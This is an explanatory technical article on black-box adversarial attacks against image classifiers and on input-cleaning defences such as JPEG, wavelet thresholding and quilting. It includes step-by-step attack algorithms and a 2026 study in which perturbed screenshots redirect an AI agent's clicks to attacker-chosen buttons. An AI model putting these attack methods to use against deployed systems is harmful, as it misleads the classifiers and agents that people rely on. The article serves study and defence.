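# Do attacks built in frequency, wavelet or sparse domains get past defences that clean the input?

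## Black-box attacks, input cleaning and image transforms

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels, scores each class on a fixed list, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that correctly labels an image as a tiger cat, but labels it as a bus after a small change to the pixel values. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces adversarial examples back to spam filters in 2004, and the gradient methods that produce them for neural networks to 2013.

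One family of defences cleans every input before classification, using JPEG compression, a wavelet denoiser or, in newer systems, a diffusion model (a generative network that removes noise). These defences assume that the perturbation is faint compared with the image, so a suitable filter should remove it and keep the image. Many early attacks fit this assumption because they spread a fine speckle over the whole picture. But an attacker can also build the perturbation from smooth waves, wavelets or a few large coefficients, which the cleaning step has to keep for the picture to remain recognisable. Researchers disagree about how far such attacks defeat cleaning, partly because papers use different terms and measurements.

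### How large is a small change?

Write an image as a list $x$ of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes), $k$ is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label and $y$ the correct one. An adversarial example is a valid image $x' = x + \delta$ with

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

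Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the experiment allows. An attack with this goal is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker picks a class in advance and needs $f(x')$ to equal it.

The subscript $p$ stands for the way of measuring size:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0 .$$

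The L2 size is the Euclidean distance, the L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, and the L0 size is the number of values changed. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 size divided by the number of values $k$, or $\text{MSE} = \|\delta\|_2^2 / k$.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, count a perturbation as imperceptible if its MSE is below 0.001. For an image with 150,528 values, that limit equals an L2 size of 12.27. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes every value by about 0.032, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An L-infinity limit of 0.05, also common, permits an MSE of up to 0.0025.

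None of these numbers measures what people see. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) blends a husky into a photograph of a lighthouse. The dog is plainly visible, but the change has an L2 size of only 7.23 and an L-infinity size of 0.06, and even a similarity index built to mimic human vision gives 0.98 out of 1. This matters particularly for smooth perturbations, because a faint blotch may be easier or harder to spot than a faint speckle of the same L2 size.

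### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss (the model's error) would rise or fall for a tiny change in each pixel. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker changes the image step by step in the direction that increases the loss most, trimming the result after each step to keep the total change within $\varepsilon$.

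A black-box attacker has no access to the model's parameters or gradients. Gray-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but its definition varies. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray-box attacker as one who knows the classifier completely but does not know that a defence stands in front of it. NIST uses the term for any partial knowledge, such as knowing an architecture without its parameters or a model without its training data. Some authors, Brunner notes, wanted to rename the black-box setting "gray-box" because the attacker nearly always knows something, if only what task the model performs, but the proposal did not catch on. Below, "gray-box" has the narrow meaning used by Guo, Rana and colleagues.

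The term "black-box" covers two different kinds of attack. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define it as query access, meaning the attacker may submit any image and see the output. In the black-box experiments of Guo, Rana and colleagues, the attacker never queries the target. They craft the images on a network trained on ordinary photographs and then test them on a network trained on transformed ones. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) puts both kinds under the same heading. One paper can therefore report that cleaning stops "black-box attacks" and another that black-box attacks get through, and both can be right, because the attacker in the first never accessed the defended system, while the attacker in the second sent it thousands of images.

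"Adaptive" also has two senses. In Brunner's title, it describes an attacker who adjusts each query based on the answers so far. More often, and throughout the sections below, it means an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute for the target model, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and sends the resulting image to the target. This often works because different networks make mistakes in overlapping regions of image space. The attacker may train the substitute on labels obtained from the target, or use several public models and not query the target until the attack image is finished.

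Brunner calls transfer attacks strong but brittle. If the substitute model's gradient points in a direction that doesn't help against the target, further steps along it make the attack worse, and the attacker gets no feedback showing this.

### Score-based attacks: a gradient from queries

A score-based attacker sees the scores, or at least some of them, and can use them to estimate the gradient. Let $\ell(x)$ be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. The attacker draws random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, nudges the image a small distance $\sigma$ forwards and backwards along each, and computes

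$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell(x + \sigma u_i) - \ell(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i .$$

This is the paired estimate that Ilyas and colleagues took from work on evolution strategies, written here for the margin instead of a class probability. Each bracket, divided by $2\sigma$, is the slope of the margin along one direction, and the sum weights each direction by its slope. For example, if an image has two pixels and its true gradient is (3, 1), the slope along (1, 1) is 4, which contributes (4, 4), and the slope along (1, −1) is 2, which contributes (2, −2). The average is (3, 1), the true gradient, obtained from four queries and no knowledge of the model. With 150,528 values, trying enough directions for an exact answer is impractical, but a rough estimate is enough. The attacker takes a small step that lowers the margin, trims the result to the permitted size, and estimates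 again.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2018 on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 78% accuracy, using randomly chosen target classes and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. When the attacker could see all the scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top class and its score, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. With only the top label, the attack took 2.7 million queries and succeeded on 90% of 100 images. They estimated that a million calls to one commercial image service cost about $2,400.

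Many score-based attacks do not estimate the gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, random search, in which the attacker proposes a change, keeps it if the margin falls, and otherwise discards it and proposes another. The proposal can be anything, such as Gaussian noise, a coloured square or a single cosine wave. Attackers can use transform domains to choose these proposals, or to choose the directions $u_i$ in the gradient estimate. If the attacker draws only smooth directions, the finished perturbation will be smooth.

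### Decision-based attacks: one step along the boundary

If the system returns only a label, small changes to the image usually leave it unchanged, and the slopes above are all zero. Brendel and colleagues got round this with the boundary attack, which starts from an image $x'$ that the model already labels differently from the original image $x$. This can be random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. The attacker then moves $x'$ towards $x$ while keeping the label wrong. One iteration goes as follows.

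1. Compute $d = x - x'$, the line from the current image to the original.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $r$ and remove the part that lies along this line: $r_\perp = r - \frac{r \cdot d}{\|d\|_2^2}\, d$.
3. Step sideways to $z = x' + a\,\|d\|_2\, \frac{r_\perp}{\|r_\perp\|_2}$, where $a$ is a small step size, and correct $z$ slightly so that it is no farther from $x$ than $x'$ was.
4. Step inwards to $z' = z + b\,(x - z)$, which shortens the distance to the original by the fraction $b$.
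5. Query the model on $z'$. If the label is still wrong, $z'$ becomes the new $x'$. If not, keep the old $x'$ and draw new noise.

The attacker tunes both step sizes during the attack. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, $a$ is too large. If the inward steps fail too often, the attacker reduces $b$, and once $b$ is close to zero the attack has converged. Checking the sideways step separately requires a second query per iteration.

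The result is about as good as a white-box attack's, but takes far more computation. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries to convergence, where a fast white-box method called DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. An attacker who accepts a barely visible change can stop much earlier. Guo, Frank and Weinberger needed a median of 4,020 queries to bring the ordinary boundary attack below an MSE of 0.001. Most of the wasted queries are in step 2, where, according to Brunner, the attack often tests hundreds of random directions before it advances once. An attacker who can guess which directions are worth trying therefore needs far fewer queries.

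Later methods need fewer queries, though current sources disagree about how many fewer. NIST says recent black-box techniques typically need under 1,000, based on one paper that used Bayesian optimisation. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still reports up to tens of thousands for decision-based attacks. Both figures can be correct, because the number of queries depends on the size of perturbation at which the attacker stopped and the kind of error the attacker wanted.

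### The defended system

Call the cleaning step $t$. The defended system labels an image by computing $f(t(x))$, and the attack succeeds if

$$f(t(x + \delta)) \neq y .$$

Cleaning the input is one of several ways to hinder a black-box attacker. Javeri and colleagues leave the input unchanged and distort the returned scores so that the attacker's gradient estimate points the wrong way. Other defences watch for long series of nearly identical queries. A cleaning step $t$ is unusual among these because it is inside the system under attack. A query attacker who sends $x + \delta$ gets an answer about $t(x + \delta)$, whether or not the attacker knows that $t$ exists. Brunner points out that the attacker can treat the cleaning step as part of the black box. Any gradient estimated from the answers is then the gradient of the whole pipeline. A transfer attacker gets no such feedback and fixes $\delta$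 before $t$ is applied.

However, a cleaning step can leave the attacker with poor feedback. Suppose $t$ rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to the input then affects only the few values near a threshold, so the attacker learns little about the other pixels from the change in score. White-box attackers face the same problem, because the gradient through such a step is zero or undefined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes two methods, one for this problem and one for defences that act at random. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the cleaning step normally but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. This function is often just the identity, since $t(x)$ is close to $x$. Expectation over transformation handles random defences by averaging the gradient over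 many random draws. Both methods need the gradient of the classifier or of a substitute.

### Writing an image in waves and wavelets

Pixels are one way to describe an image. An orthonormal transform gives another: it multiplies the list of pixels by a matrix $W$ with $W^{\mathsf T} W = I$, producing coefficients $c = Wx$, from which $x = W^{\mathsf T} c$ recovers the image exactly. Each coefficient says how much of one fixed pattern the image contains. Such a transform conserves energy, the sum of squares:

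$$\|Wx\|_2 = \|x\|_2 .$$

A perturbation of L2 size 5 in the coefficients also has L2 size 5 in the pixels, so an attacker can use the same budget for both. The L-infinity and L0 sizes do not carry over, because changing one coefficient may alter every pixel. In this literature, "sparse" can therefore describe either an attack on a handful of pixels or an attack on a handful of coefficients, which may change the whole picture.

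The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses cosine waves as its patterns. Along a line of $d$ pixels, numbered from 0 to $d-1$, the wave of frequency $q$ has at pixel $i$ the value

$$w_q(i) = s_q \cos\frac{\pi q\,(2i+1)}{2d},$$

where $s_0 = \sqrt{1/d}$ and $s_q = \sqrt{2/d}$ for every other frequency. These factors make the transform orthonormal. For one colour channel $X$ of $d \times d$ pixels, a coefficient is the sum over all pixels of the pixel value times one vertical and one horizontal wave:

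$$C_{q,r} = \sum_{i,j} w_q(i)\, w_r(j)\, X_{i,j} .$$

The coefficient $C_{0,0}$ is $d$ times the average brightness. Low frequencies represent broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies represent fine texture. JPEG applies this transform to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, while Guo, Frank and Weinberger apply it to the whole image.

A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and sets the rest to zero. For a $d \times d$ image, a filter with ratio $\rho$ keeps only the $\rho d \times \rho d$ coefficients in the low-frequency corner. At $\rho = 1/8$, that is 28 × 28 for each colour of a 224 × 224 image, or 2,352 of the 150,528 coefficients. The filter is linear, so $t(x + \delta) = t(x) + t(\delta)$. If the attacker builds $\delta$ from only the slow waves that the filter keeps, then $t(\delta) = \delta$, and the filter leaves the perturbation unchanged.

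A cosine wave runs across the entire block. A wavelet is a pattern with a place as well as a scale, and the Haar wavelet is the simplest. Take a row of four pixels $x_1, \dots, x_4$. Its Haar coefficients are

$$\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{2}, \quad \frac{x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4}{2}, \quad \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad \frac{x_3-x_4}{\sqrt2}.$$

The first coefficient gives the overall level, the second gives the contrast between the left and right halves, and the last two give the fine detail within each half. For the pixel row 9, 7, 3, 1 (on a scale of 0 to 10), the coefficients are 10, 6, 1.41 and 1.41. The energy, or sum of squares, is 140 in both forms: 81 + 49 + 9 + 1 for the pixels and 100 + 36 + 2 + 2 for the coefficients. The first two coefficients contain 97% of it.

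Photographs are sparse in the DCT and wavelet domains, meaning that a small share of their coefficients carries most of the energy. Compression and denoising both rely on this. Random noise of equal strength in every pixel stays evenly spread over the coefficients after an orthonormal transform, so it adds only a little to each of the few large coefficients that hold most of the image. A denoiser can therefore pick a threshold $T$, treat coefficients with $|c| \le T$ as noise, and rebuild the image from the rest. Hard thresholding sets those small coefficients to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Soft thresholding also shrinks the others towards zero by $T$, replacing $c$ with $\text{sign}(c)\max(|c| - T, 0)$.

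With $T = 3$, hard thresholding turns the row 9, 7, 3, 1 into 8, 8, 2, 2. The fine detail is gone and the edge in the middle is intact. Now let an attacker add one of two perturbations:

| Perturbation | Haar coefficients after the attack | What hard thresholding at 3 returns |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10, 6, 1.41, 1.41 | 8, 8, 2, 2 |
| +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 10, 6, 2.12, 2.12 | 8, 8, 2, 2 |
| +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 10, 7, 1.41, 1.41 | 8.5, 8.5, 1.5, 1.5 |

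The two perturbations have the same L2, L-infinity and L0 size, but the cleaning step removes the alternating one completely and leaves the other unchanged. Soft thresholding also fails to remove the second perturbation, because it turns the coefficient 6 into 3 and the perturbed coefficient 7 into 4, which preserves the difference of 1. The attacker can find which coefficient to change without knowing anything about the classifier, by computing the image's large coefficients.

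In the example, the attacker used the same transform as the defender, but in the DCT the surviving pattern is split between two coefficients, with about 85% of its energy on the slowest wave and the rest on the fastest. To succeed, the attack must also affect the classifier after it gets through the filter.

A low-pass filter keeps the same set of low frequencies for every image, while thresholding keeps whichever coefficients are large in the image at hand. The two sets overlap heavily because photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies. But a sharp edge or a striped shirt also produces large coefficients at fine scales, which thresholding would keep and a low-pass filter would remove.

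### Measuring success

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the system still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the desired error. If the attacker works only on images that the system labelled correctly before the attack, a classifier with 78% accuracy and an untargeted attack success rate of 50% has a robust accuracy of 39%. Guo, Rana and colleagues instead count every prediction that the attack changed, correct or not. Cleaning causes some errors by itself, so Guo, Frank and Weinberger attack only images that the system still labels correctly after cleaning.

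Comparisons between attacks also depend on which errors count as success. ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, and an untargeted attack succeeds even if it only changes the label from minibus to pickup truck. Brunner considers this a weak demonstration and uses only targeted attacks. High success rates in untargeted tests are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they appear.

Experimenters combine perturbation size and query count in two ways. They may fix both in advance. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), for example, defines a score-based attack as finding an error within a given perturbation size and number of queries. The boundary attack does not fit this scheme well, because it starts with a misclassified image and only the distance improves. Experimenters therefore report the distance it reaches after a set number of queries, or the queries it needs to reach a set distance. Median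 query counts can make an attack look better than it is if they cover only successful runs. Distances are also hard to compare, because Brendel and colleagues report the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of values, while Guo, Rana and colleagues divide the L2 size of the perturbation by that of the image.

Every measured robust accuracy here is an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack can lower it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at the perturbation size tested, but a failed attack may have missed one because of its method or its budget.

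## The case for cleaning inputs with simple image operations

The case for simple cleaning rests on two weaknesses of a black-box attacker. To stay unnoticed, the attacker has to keep every change faint, and many ordinary image operations discard faint detail. Without access to the model, the attacker also tends to craft the image on a substitute, so the perturbation fits the target imperfectly and a little more disturbance may undo it. A defender can exploit both without knowing which attack is coming. Cleaning also takes little computing time. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, compressed 50,000 ImageNet photographs in at most 107 seconds on a desktop computer, 14 times faster than a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

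### What JPEG deletes

JPEG is the standard example. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, divide it into five steps:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Shrink the colour channels, since people see fine colour detail poorly.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and compute the 64 DCT coefficients of each block.
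4. Divide each coefficient by its own constant from a quantisation table and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Store the whole numbers without further loss.

To display the picture, the decoder multiplies each whole number by its constant and reverses the earlier steps. Nearly all the loss happens in steps 2 and 4. The table's constants are generally larger for fast waves than for slow ones, and a lower quality setting makes them larger.

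Rounding turns a coefficient $c$ with table constant $s$ into

$$\hat c = s \cdot \text{round}(c/s).$$

When an attacker adds $e$ to $c$, the change disappears if $c$ and $c + e$ round to the same multiple of $s$. If a rounding boundary lies between them, the output moves by a whole step $s$, which can be larger than $|e|$. When $c$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, a change smaller than $s$ crosses one with probability $|e|/s$, so the average shift is $s \cdot |e|/s = |e|$. Rounding alone therefore replaces many small changes with a few large ones, without weakening the perturbation on average.

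JPEG still filters out faint changes because most blocks of a photograph have fast-wave coefficients near zero. These lie in the middle of the interval from $-s/2$ to $s/2$ that rounds to zero, and a faint change can't move them past either end. Suppose an attack moves the brightness of every pixel in a block by 8 of the 255 steps, up or down at random. Its L2 size within the block is 64, and the DCT spreads it over the 64 coefficients at about 8 each. If the constant for a fast wave is 50, a coefficient near zero has to move by about 25 to survive, so rounding deletes almost all of the perturbation there. A change of 8 gets through about four times in five for a slow wave whose constant is 10. An attacker who put the whole perturbation into a single fast wave would have a coefficient of about 64, which rounds to 50 and survives. So JPEG deletes changes that are spread thinly over waves where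 the photograph has little energy.

Shrinking the colour channels removes a different kind of speckle. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) attacked a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. DeepFool's success rate fell most steeply at JPEG quality 100, where rounding does very little. They suggest that DeepFool may act mainly through the colour channels, which JPEG shrinks at every quality setting. Lowering the quality helped further up to a point, after which errors rose again, probably because of the compression artefacts.

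The 2018 tests show the same trade-off on ImageNet. Two of the attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss, and iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which repeats this in small steps. The attacker knew the classifier, a ResNet-50, but not the cleaning step, so this was a gray-box test. The L2 norm of the perturbations was 5% to 6% of the image's.

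| Cleaning step | Accuracy without attack (%) | Under I-FGSM (%) | Under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.59 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23 | 57.86 | 46.66 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32 | 61.47 | 50.53 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 71.05 | 60.09 | 51.06 |

JPEG compression at quality 50 lowers accuracy on clean images by about three points and raises accuracy under I-FGSM from 7% to 61%. Reducing the quality to 20 lowers clean accuracy by almost five more points and adds only one point under I-FGSM, though it adds five under FGSM.

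Strong compression can lower accuracy much more than this. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), strong JPEG compression alone lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 80.10% to 66.29% and that of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 80.00% to 70.66%. Compressed images were also easier to attack. PGD reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 9.67% on ordinary images and 0.98% on compressed ones. In that test the attacker perturbed the images after compression, whereas a cleaning step compresses them after the attack. The result therefore applies to images that were already compressed when they were attacked, and it doesn't contradict the table.

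### Other cheap operations

Guo, Rana and colleagues compared JPEG with several alternatives. The simplest is bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. They kept 3 bits, which gives eight levels about 36 brightness steps apart. The arithmetic is the same as for JPEG, but pixel values don't cluster around the levels the way fast-wave coefficients cluster around zero. A change of 8 steps therefore pushes roughly 22% of the values over a boundary, and each of those moves by 36. This suggests that bit-depth reduction is a weak filter, and they found both it and JPEG weak once the attacker had access to the retrained network behind the filter.

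Total variation minimisation discards half the pixels at random and looks for the simplest image that agrees with the rest. If $M$ is 1 for each kept pixel and 0 for each discarded one, the cleaned image $z$ minimises

$$\|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \text{TV}(z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\lambda$ is 0.03, and the total variation TV adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. This penalises fast patterns most. In a flat row of four equal pixels, the perturbation +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 adds 3 to the sum of differences, while +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 adds only 1. The random choice of pixels also keeps the attacker from knowing in advance which values will count.

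Image quilting goes further and replaces every pixel of the incoming image with pixels from clean photographs. The defender collects a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from these photographs. For each part of the incoming image, the algorithm finds the most similar patches in this collection, uses either the nearest or one of the ten nearest chosen at random, and joins neighbouring patches along the least visible seam. The attacker can still influence which patches the algorithm picks. The resulting picture is visibly patchy, and an ordinary network classifies it much less accurately even when nobody has attacked the original image.

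Soft-thresholding of wavelet coefficients, which the previous section illustrated on four pixels, has the firmest theory behind it. Shaham and colleagues use a classical threshold from Donoho and Johnstone,

$$T = \sigma \sqrt{2 \ln n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ the number of coefficients. Among $n$ coefficients of pure Gaussian noise, the largest is usually about this size, so nearly all the noise falls below $T$. For one channel of 224 × 224 pixels, $T$ is about 4.7 times $\sigma$. Donoho proved that this method is close to the best possible for removing Gaussian noise. The proof assumes that the noise is random, however, and an attacker chooses the perturbation.

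### Results against transfer attacks

In their black-box tests, Guo, Rana and colleagues transferred attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50. Retraining the target network on transformed photographs made every cleaning step far more effective. The retrained quilting network resisted 80% to 90% of all four attacks (FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner), even when the perturbation approached 8% of the image's L2 size. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest L2 change that flips the label, normally produce changes much smaller than this, so the researchers scaled those perturbations up.

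Their best system averaged predictions over quilted images, total variation reconstructions and random crops, and used a different network, Inception-v4, as the classifier. It scored 75.10% on clean images and between 70.37% and 71.52% under the four attacks, at a perturbation size of 6%. They base their claim to eliminate 90% of strong black-box attacks on this result. Clean accuracy fell more when they used a single cleaning step with a ResNet-50, from about 76% to 70% with quilting, 66% with total variation minimisation and 65% with cropping.

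The corresponding gray-box figure is 60%. In this setting the attacker had the retrained network, and the networks classified at most about half the attacked images correctly. Their accuracy was still far better than that of ensemble adversarial training, a rival defence that trains the network on adversarial examples made for several models. Against DeepFool, accuracy was 51.51% with the combined cleaning steps and 1.84% with the rival. The rival did better than any single cleaning step against FGSM, the attack it had trained on.

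SHIELD builds a similar system from JPEG alone. It compresses each 8 × 8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so an attacker cannot predict how strongly a given block will be compressed. It then combines the votes of four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities. Accuracy on clean images falls from 75.59% to 72.11%. Das and colleagues report that SHIELD eliminates up to 94% of black-box attacks, by which they too mean attacks that use no queries and are made with access to the original network but not the retrained ones.

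The 94% equals the share of lost accuracy that SHIELD recovered against DeepFool. The attack cut accuracy to 9.78%, and SHIELD raised it to 71.88%. By the same calculation, SHIELD recovered 85% under I-FGSM and 71% under FGSM. DeepFool is the easiest of these attacks to undo because it stops almost as soon as the label flips. Its perturbations measured only 0.2% of the image's L2 size, and even JPEG compression at quality 100 restored accuracy to 74.41%. The FGSM and I-FGSM figures are a better guide to how SHIELD performs against an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget.

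A simpler version also did well against attacks that its designers had not chosen. Das and colleagues entered a defence that compressed images at three JPEG quality levels, without random blocks or retraining, in a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS. It came 16th out of more than 100 entries.

A transfer attack can fail because the cleaning step removed the perturbation or because the perturbation would not have fooled the target model anyway. Only a test without cleaning can show which. Shaham and colleagues ran this comparison with 1,000 adversarial images crafted on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4. Perturbations with an L2 norm below 8% of the image's lowered accuracy only modestly, even with no defence. No cleaning step helped in this range, because there was almost no damage to repair and cleaning caused errors of its own. Above 8%, JPEG compression helped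 against FGSM and I-FGSM but not much against Carlini-Wagner, while soft-thresholding helped against I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner.

The transfer results in SHIELD fit this explanation. Inception-v4 scored 80.2% on clean images and 79.00% on Carlini-Wagner images crafted on a ResNet-50, and the best JPEG setting was quality 100, the least compression available. The attack had probably failed before JPEG was applied. The 90% and 94% figures likewise combine the effects of cleaning the image and of giving the target different weights from the substitute. A defender may not care which of the two stopped the attack, but the difference matters once attackers learn to make perturbations that transfer better.

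Gray-box tests give clearer evidence that cleaning itself works, since the attack nearly always succeeds when the defender removes the cleaning step. JPEG did best overall in the gray-box tests of Shaham and colleagues, at quality 23, although soft-thresholding overtook it against large FGSM perturbations. JPEG also came first in their two white-box tests, both of which used single-step attacks. They did not retrain the networks, and measured the cost on clean images directly:

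| Cleaning step | Clean accuracy, Inception-v3 (%) | Clean accuracy, Inception-v4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| soft-thresholding | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| coarse wavelet approximation | 90.1 | 93.3 |
| JPEG, quality 23 | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| low-pass filter | 85.5 | 89.0 |

Of these operations, soft-thresholding harms clean images the least and low-pass filtering harms them the most. One likely reason is that thresholding keeps sharp edges, which the low-pass filter blurs.

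### Wavelets instead of block-wise cosines

JPEG2000 replaces JPEG's 8 × 8 cosine blocks with a wavelet transform of the image, so it leaves no block edges. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with an attacker who knew the network but not the compression. At the strongest compression each program allowed, JPEG2000 raised accuracy under a weak FGSM attack from 22.1% to 63.4%, while JPEG raised it only to 47.5%. The gap was wider under an iterative attack, with accuracy at 51.1% for JPEG2000 and 22.9% for JPEG.

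The comparison favours JPEG2000 because its smallest files were about half the size of JPEG's, so it discarded more. When Aydemir and colleagues matched the distortion, JPEG2000 led in nine of sixteen comparisons, JPEG led in six, and one was a tie. The choice of transform mattered much less than the amount of compression. They don't report accuracy on clean images, which heavy compression probably lowers. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) reports that a network retrained on JPEG2000 images scored 90.27% on clean compressed images and 81.59% under FGSM, while the ordinary network scored 62.72% under FGSM.

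A more elaborate design uses wavelets to clean the input and a second network to repair the damage the cleaning does. Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, consider a defender who has neither the model's weights nor its training data. Their wavelet noise remover keeps all the coarse coefficients and only the largest detail coefficients, because they observed that attacks disturb the coarse ones least relative to their size.

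On CIFAR-10, with an old and fairly small network called AlexNet as the target, discarding all details cut clean accuracy from 82.58% to 31.19%. Keeping half of them restored it fully but also let the attack through. A compromise was found by measuring how often the label survives the filter on clean images and on attacked ones, then raising the number of details until the sum of the two rates stopped growing. This gave 16% of the details for CIFAR-10. The second network, the regenerator, then fills in missing detail. It is trained on synthetic images to make a substitute model give the same answers for clean and attacked inputs.

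"Black-box" again means transfer here, but the attacker is better informed. The attacker queries the complete pipeline, trains a copy on its outputs and crafts the images on that copy, so the attacker imitates the cleaning step too. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, accuracy was 11.65% without a defence, 34.02% with the noise remover and 50.63% with the regenerator as well. When the attacker's copy had the same architecture as the target, accuracy with the full defence was only 40.56%. Accuracy on clean images fell to 77.92% with the noise remover and to 73.77% with both parts, the latter almost nine points below the original model.

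This attacker is the strongest in the black-box tests above, and the defence still stopped many of its attacks. But the attacker used its queries to build the copy, not to adjust the perturbation. None of these tests used a score-based or decision-based attack.

### Tests from 2026

Simple cleaning proved effective on a newer kind of system in *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, August 2026), which attacked two models that locate screen elements, OS-Atlas and UGround. Each model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the coordinates where an AI agent should click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the correct element, and a targeted attack succeeds if the click lands on an element the attacker chose, such as a checkout button. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

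| Cleaning step | OS-Atlas: clean accuracy (%) | OS-Atlas: untargeted / targeted success (%) | UGround: clean accuracy (%) | UGround: untargeted / targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.20 | 75.07 / 44.86 | 88.29 | 72.93 / 62.67 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 79.25 | 19.61 / 4.55 | 87.50 | 16.83 / 3.75 |
| mild Gaussian blur | 80.82 | 20.92 / 3.12 | 87.66 | 13.09 / 2.25 |

Some of the remaining untargeted successes are errors that the cleaning itself causes. On OS-Atlas, JPEG alone breaks at least 6% of the tasks the model would otherwise get right, so the attack accounts for less than 19.61%. The targeted figures are better evidence because an accidental error rarely lands on the attacker's chosen element. Those figures fall by about 90% or more.

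By the definitions used here, this is a gray-box test because the attacker knew the model but not the cleaning step. A black-box attacker would start from a weaker position. Even without cleaning, images that Ran and Zhao crafted on OS-Atlas fooled UGround in only 17.01% of untargeted attempts, and images crafted on UGround fooled OS-Atlas in 38.56%. They warn that their results do not show robustness against an attack optimised through the cleaning step. Shin and Song had already bypassed the JPEG defence this way by making JPEG differentiable, according to *Keep It Real* (2025).

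Attackers can also prepare for cleaning without knowing which kind to expect. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with pixel changes of at most 3/255. With JPEG cleaning, accuracy was 52.69% under PGD but only 2.75% under the Structure Invariant Attack, which averages gradients over copies of the image with randomly resized, rotated or noisy blocks so that the perturbation works under many distortions. On clean images, JPEG lowered accuracy only from 94.89% to 94.63%.

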